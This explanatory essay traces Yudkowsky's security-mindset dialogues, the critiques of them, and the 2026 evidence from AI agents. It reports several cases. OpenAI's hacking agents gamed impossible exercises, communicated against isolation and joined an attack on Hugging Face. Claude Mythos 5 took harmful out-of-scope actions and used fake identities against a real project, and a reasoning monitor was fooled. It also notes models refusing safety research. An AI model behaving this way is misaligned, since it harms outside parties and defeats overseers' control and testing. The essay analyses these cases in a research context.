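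*p*′ = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If Topaz accepts a few tips and his odds improve fivefold, they are still 200,000 to 1 against. The same fivefold improvement has very different effects elsewhere on the curve:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (1,000,000 to 1 against) | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
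| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 4.0 |

As such improvements accumulate, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. To reach Amber's 10%, Topaz would have to multiply his odds by about 111,000, which takes eight fivefold improvements. Coral therefore recommends giving up on hopeless projects and working on those that start with, say, a 15% chance of success, where it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

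The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on two judgments. One is that help multiplies the odds, which Coral says is often the case. The other is the starting figure of a million to one, which the dialogue doesn't back with any calculation.

### From drones to AGI

Near the end of the dialogue, which never mentions AGI, Coral asks whether the same caution might be needed wherever a complex system must stay robust under "strong external or internal optimization pressures". Fraudsters trying to trick the drones are an external pressure. The drones' own pricing software could be an internal one, since it searches for profitable trades and might find a kind that its makers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. An AGI that searches for plans puts the same pressure on every other part of its own system, including the parts meant to keep it safe. Amber predicts that Topaz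 would find Coral's point too abstract, or say that testing the drones for crashes and overpayments was enough.

One reader thought the message was plain if you replaced the drone company with an "AGI research lab". Another applied Coral's point about time to a race between several groups to build AGI. If some of the groups expect the first AGI to give its owner an unassailable lead, and the groups differ in how much they worry about safety, the first AGI will probably come from a group that took less care.

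Coral's remark about OpenBSD also has a close parallel on Arbital. The *Minimality principle*, a page that Yudkowsky last edited on 19 October 2017, argues that because a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the AGIs following it from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking that the plan requires from the AI, and a plan with few risky-looking actions may still need very dangerous thinking. If searching for strategies across every domain is dangerous but sometimes necessary, such searches should be rare and visible to the programmers, who must approve them beforehand and check the results afterwards.

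The parallel is an interpretation, since neither text refers to the other. In both cases the builders give up abilities so that people have less to check. But OpenBSD's developers can leave a feature out and let anyone who needs it use Ubuntu. An AGI built on the Minimality Principle still has to be capable enough to stop other AGIs, which limits what its makers can leave out. They also may not have time for two extra years of careful work if the next AGI could destroy the world within six months.

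### Is the talent rare?

Coral says security mindset seems to be a talent separate from both general intelligence and programming ability, and infers this from how insecure the internet is. In a comment on MIRI's first dialogue, Maxwell called the evidence for an innate quality "pretty thin". Exam scores in his security class had a single peak, and he would have expected two if people either had the ability or lacked it. That is weak evidence too, because students choose such classes and exams mostly test what the teacher taught. Coral had said in the first dialogue that practice helps a great deal and that this isn't "untrainable genius", so Maxwell was attacking a stronger claim than hers. A commenter defending Yudkowsky agreed that he had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable, and thought he had only meant to make readers aware of the hypothesis.

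Maxwell's better argument was that poor incentives are another explanation for insecure software. He had worked at a company that suffered a major data breach and hired expensive consultants to review its code. It still set up no security team and skipped a basic step that would have prevented the same flaw from recurring. He thought companies neglect security because nobody gets promoted for silently preventing an attack. Another reader added that Topaz might be acting sensibly for someone who wants to get rich, since he could sell the company for billions before anything went wrong. If poor incentives explain the internet's poor security, we can infer little from it about how rare the talent is.

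Schneier wrote that teaching a security mindset is far harder than teaching expertise in a field like cryptography. But he also described a university course that was trying to teach it, and said anyone can practice by looking at the world as an attacker would. Some teachers still set this as homework. In Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, students read Schneier's essay and then share their own observations with the class. The exercise shows that teachers think practice is worthwhile, but not how much it helps.

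A reader's account of two large companies is more informative. The first, which made medical equipment, put one of its own development managers in charge of security, sent him to training courses and hacker conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real professionals. This is a way out of Graham's paradox, but it's too slow for someone in as much of a hurry as Topaz. The second company tried the same thing, but its security staff left because they were fed up with having so little influence, much as Coral would have predicted.

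Other readers wanted to avoid the problem of persuasion by putting the drones in a safe test environment and paying anyone who could break them. This was a reasonable point, since a bounty gets people to search hard for flaws before customers are at risk. One reply was that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that seem minor to the person in charge, so someone would still have to persuade Topaz that the bugs mattered.

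Maxwell also disliked the tone. He compared Yudkowsky to a militant vegan and thought the dialogue might make it harder to talk with AI developers about safety. The commenter defending Yudkowsky replied that he and others had considered such risks before publishing. This dispute is about whether the dialogue will persuade people like Topaz, not about how likely his project is to succeed.

### Are the odds that bad?

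Even if the talent were common and easy to teach, Topaz's project would be in trouble as long as he ignored the people who had it. Three other objections concern the odds that a careless project succeeds.

Maxwell asked whether Coral could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. Coral admits that she has never met Topaz and may have a false picture of him. To allow for that, suppose there is a 1% chance that Amber has misdescribed the project and that it has a 15% chance of success. Its overall chance is then about 0.15%, and a fivefold improvement in the odds, whether or not she has misdescribed it, raises this to about 0.47%. That gain is about 800 times what Coral's figures imply. "A million to one" is therefore far too confident, though effort might still do more good elsewhere.

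His second objection was PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud, though its founders had no idea at first that fraud would be a problem. PayPal's success casts doubt on Coral's number, although a single case doesn't show that careless firms usually recover. If a thousand payment firms had started out as unprepared as PayPal, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 0.1%. Topaz may be worse than PayPal's founders, since he dismisses the problem when somebody raises it. But PayPal shows that a firm can learn security after launch if its early failures don't destroy it.

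The third objection came from a reader who had worked for a firm that advised companies on fraud. The reader argued that banks and card companies lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs, so they take some precautions and skip the elaborate ones that security experts would like. Schneier's *Future of Malware* quotes a similar account, in which banks had so far found it cheaper to pass their audits and pay for the fraud. Another reader replied that small holes might unexpectedly grow. Banks also don't fit the curve's division of projects into successes and failures, because a bank with a tolerable level of fraud is neither perfectly secure nor ruined.

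It was about ordinary computer security and expressly left AGI aside. Coral makes a similar exception, since she thinks it reasonable to fix bugs as they appear when a failure can't destroy anything important. She asks whether each drone carries only a little of the company's cash, whether the company could repay every customer for a day's losses, and whether staff check paper receipts daily. Amber answers "Nope!" Topaz could still adopt all three measures, and they would cap his losses even if his software stayed insecure. It is hard to see what would similarly limit the damage from an AGI smarter than its makers.

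## Disputes and evidence on whether security thinking fits AI, up to 2026

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* made an early challenge to the comparison with computer security. This was probably Paul Christiano, since the commenter calls the field "AI control", which was also the name of Christiano's blog on Arbital. Christiano also questioned the Omni Test.

The critic noticed that Yudkowsky often appealed to security where no intelligent enemy existed yet, in order to argue that a design might create one. This runs together two worries:

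- You optimize a system for X, and you dislike the result when X reaches its extreme.
- You optimize for X but get a system that pursues something else, Y, and you dislike the result when Y reaches its extreme.

AIXI is an example of the first worry because it pursues exactly the reward in its formula. An example of the second would be a model that was trained to give true answers but learned to give whatever answers its graders believe. It would score the same as a truthful model until the graders made a mistake.

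The critic accepted the security analogy for the first worry, since anyone who runs a maximizer should allow for it maximizing very well. The critic also expected most serious people to agree that the second worry is a real problem, but the page only asserted that this worry resembled a security problem. The critic found it "considerably more speculative" to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence.

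Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that safe AI is hard for some of the same reasons as cryptography. On the first worry, about extreme results, he argued that designers who try to foresee one are pitting their own search of the options against the AI's. On the second, he thought that optimizing for one goal produces, by default, something that pursues another. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people need technical training to understand that criterion and feel no loyalty to it when they do. Training a Go program also produces something that pursues only a goal related to winning, but because the board is small and the rules are fixed, engineers can bring that goal close enough to winning.

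He saw two links between the second worry and security. First, an advanced system that pursues Y may deliberately pass itself off as one that pursues X. Second, designers who have fixed the differences they noticed between X and Y still don't know what differences remain, so they should write down why they think the remaining gap is small and let others attack the reasoning.

The first link requires a system that can deceive and has a reason to. Evolution shows that a search can produce minds with goals other than the one it selected for, but not how often gradient descent does this. The second link is stronger, though it applies to any fault testers might miss, whether or not the system is deceptive.

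The critic also thought discussions of security mindset tend to ignore costs. Some safety proposals fail because they would make AI a hundred times as expensive, or because they need AI development to go in an unlikely direction. Others have flaws that mainly trouble people with a security mindset. Either kind of flaw can make a plan fail, so the value of more work on one has to be weighed against the value of work on the other. The critic thought the arguments for putting security flaws first mostly relied on implausibly fast AI progress, and preferred to find workable approaches before scrutinizing them as a cryptographer would.

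Coral says nearly the opposite in the second dialogue, where she claims that nobody can add security at the end. But she is talking about a product that will soon reach customers, and the critic about research ideas that nobody has built. The critic's order of work seems reasonable as long as researchers reach the second stage before companies build the dangerous system.

### Does machine learning behave like a cryptosystem?

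In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attacked the analogy more directly. He saw no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research will work, because machine learning has odd properties. Swapping neighboring layers of a large neural network does little harm. Engineers can train copies of a model on separate tasks, add up the changes to their weights, and get one model that is good at several of the tasks. Doubling a network's size usually works without any other adjustment. In cryptography, small changes can do much more damage. For example, adding a salt after hashing a password, instead of before, makes the salt nearly useless.

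These are good reasons to distrust the intuition that any small change breaks everything. They are less relevant to Yudkowsky's claim about edge cases, because nobody chose the changes to cause harm. Pope himself noted that ChatGPT behaved well in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter.

Pope's better argument is that attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. Gradient descent does not adapt in this way to defeat an alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time. The users who trick ChatGPT are adversaries, but ChatGPT "isn't trying to jailbreak itself". Pope thought the important question was whether a system steers toward or away from inputs that would break its values. Humans aren't perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation could make anyone act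 badly, but they try to avoid both.

The 99% argument works for a single training run with no selection afterwards, but developers train many models and keep the ones that test well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technique produces 9,900 good models and 100 that cheat on tests. The tests are hard, so good models pass each one half the time, while the cheats always pass. If developers discard every model that fails a test, about 77 good models and all 100 cheats remain after seven tests. The optimization pressure comes from the developers' selection for high test scores and doesn't require gradient descent to be hostile.

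A reader replied to Pope that security differs from ordinary software engineering because attackers think about your defenses and react to them. An AI might do the same, the reader argued, so designers should ask of any proposal what happens if the AI thinks about it. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't react to what designers do. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would react and would call for a security mindset, but argued that the possibility of one doesn't make today's research adversarial. Pope also thought that large pretrained models had brought enormous progress on getting AIs to generalize as intended instead of gaming their instructions.

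The reader agreed that training is neutral but pointed out that it still searches possible programs for one that scores well. Whether that program will be an adversary depends largely on the scoring rule and the data. The reader believed that most scoring rules and datasets would not produce an aligned AI, so designers need a security mindset when choosing them. Pope expected alignment to be much easier to achieve. Both wanted to avoid creating an adversary, and Pope acknowledged that Yudkowsky did too.

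### Predicting failures and demonstrating them

A different complaint is that security culture gives pessimists too much credit. According to the forum post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, people remember the predicted breaches that happened and forget the many that didn't. Nobody notices when a large company isn't attacked, and online banking nearly always works well. Researchers also gain money and attention from alarming findings. Beginners often think up attacks that almost work, because they don't realize that competent engineers have already anticipated them. The post compares this to "seeing ghosts" in chess, where a player wastes moves on threats that aren't there.

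The remedy in the post's title is a rude hacker slogan meaning that nobody gets credit for finding a flaw without a proof of concept (POC), a working demonstration of it. The post illustrates this with an imaginary conversation set in the 1980s. A partygoer warns a programmer that a certain language makes memory errors easy, and the two agree on a defense against an attack that neither understands. In a second version, the programmer asks for a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, learns that the original idea was wrong, and returns with a real attack. They agree on a defense against that attack, but somebody finds a variant and the internet still goes down.

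The post is less hostile to Yudkowsky than its title suggests. Neither character thinks of changing the language so that such errors can't occur, which Coral would call deep security. Demonstrations improve the discussion but don't guarantee that anyone draws the right conclusion. One commenter added that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested that people without a demonstration should admit they're unsure.

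Yudkowsky held that anyone who claims expertise in AI safety should have a record of finding flaws in proposals, preferably in a formal setting where others can check them. MIRI asked new researchers to write a short program that would do something useful, or destroy the world, on a computer with unlimited power, and senior staff then argued about what it would do. This approach filters out vague warnings, but a proof about an idealized program provides little evidence of how often the models that companies train will misbehave, which is what the critics wanted to know.

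### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares brought the argument to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which draws engineering analogies from computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. They argue that training gives AIs alien drives, which may cause little trouble at first but become catastrophic when the AI is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. This is the second of the two worries from the Arbital comments, and here the AI itself is the optimizer that reaches the edge cases.

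Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in this, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. But their complaint about the analogies is fair, because computer security can show how a search finds flaws but not what drives a trained AI will have.

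The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more specific reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Carlsmith thinks the worry about alien drives has "real force" but is less alarmed by it, because people don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that would still be good under extreme optimization. This applies especially to AIs of intermediate ability, which could help make later AIs safe and which Carlsmith sees as human researchers' main responsibility.

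That seems to reject the Omni Test, but it only partly conflicts with it, because an AI can also pass by suspending itself. Carlsmith's position resembles what Arbital calls limiting, and both depend on the AI really not pursuing its flawed goals beyond the range where they are safe. He also relies on developers knowing roughly how capable their AI is, the sort of estimate Yudkowsky didn't want designers to rely on.

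### Impossible tasks

In the summer of 2026, evidence came from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a "flag" as proof. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

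Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they could work out the correct flag for any exercise, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, as far as METR could tell. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

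An impossible exercise is a clear example of an edge case. A human tester would probably have reported it as broken, but agents looking for a passing score had only dishonest ways to get one. This supports the claim that optimization pressure finds what designers overlooked. It also counts against Pope's 2023 view that adversarial pressure comes from users, because no user here was trying to make the models misbehave.

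Most of this fits the first of the critic's two worries, since the agents pursued a passing score further than anyone wanted. It fits less well that some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the group, though some of these already believed they had spoiled their chances and may have felt they had little to lose. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky had warned against plans to control AIs by setting them against each other, because people who propose such plans rarely think through how the AIs might cooperate. OpenAI's agents weren't rivals and could talk to each other, so they only partly test that warning.

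METR's investigation can't establish how common such behavior is. It covered about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, and had no comparison group with solvable exercises. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR stated that, except where its text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader of the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as plane crash investigators.

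Experiments by Anthropic provide part of the missing comparison. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize a real system, so being in the middle of a task apparently distorted the model's judgment.

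Anthropic then built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even at the lower rate, if ten agents faced such an exercise independently, at least one would take a severely harmful action about 97% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

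Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one. In Coral's terms this is ordinary paranoia, because it covers a case that somebody has already found. More encouragingly, extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test held out from training.

### Barriers and better-behaved models

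Yudkowsky's other claim, that safety must not depend on out-thinking an optimizer, is harder to test because it is advice. Experiments that change the model while keeping the situation fixed can at least show whether there is an alternative to barriers.

*Incident Report* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes hacking tests in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. Forkast, a news site, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by one of the seven models. In one case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to win over its maintainer. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*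 quotes a statement that AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Pope had also argued that sensible answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 about avoiding manipulation were a sign of what the models preferred. The replay weakens that argument because Mythos 5 could give the right answer and still attack.

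Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, so it is possible to make a model less inclined to attack, as the Non-Adversarial Principle requires, and not only to contain it better. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. In Anthropic's exercise, the harmful actions followed a belief that nothing was real. Suspecting a test could therefore make a model behave better or worse, and neither set of results gives a reliable rate for ordinary use. A model that attacks less is also still far from an AI that never looks for a way to do harm.

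The complaint about security culture is a reason to count reassuring results too. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed case of any of the four models sabotaging safety research, although some frequently refused to do the research. This makes sabotage by those models less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Barriers did fairly well in Anthropic's tests. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught behavior like that seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated, though the model may not have been trying to fool it. Anthropic wants several layers of defense, but also writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers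 fail", which is close to Arbital's advice to design an AI as though the barriers weren't there.

Two positions from Microsoft in the autumn of 2026 also have parallels on Arbital, though this isn't evidence of influence. The company's draft code of conduct requires its models to accept shutdown. Arbital's articles also call for AIs that tolerate an off-switch, but describe this as hard to achieve. Like Amber's first attempt at a safety story, Microsoft's rule states a goal without saying how to achieve it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to treat models as possible insider threats, much like employees with legitimate access who might misuse it. In Arbital's terms this is opposing the AI, which the principle allows only as a fallback. But most companies use models trained by others and can't change those models' goals, so guarding against them may be the only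 safety work these companies can do themselves.
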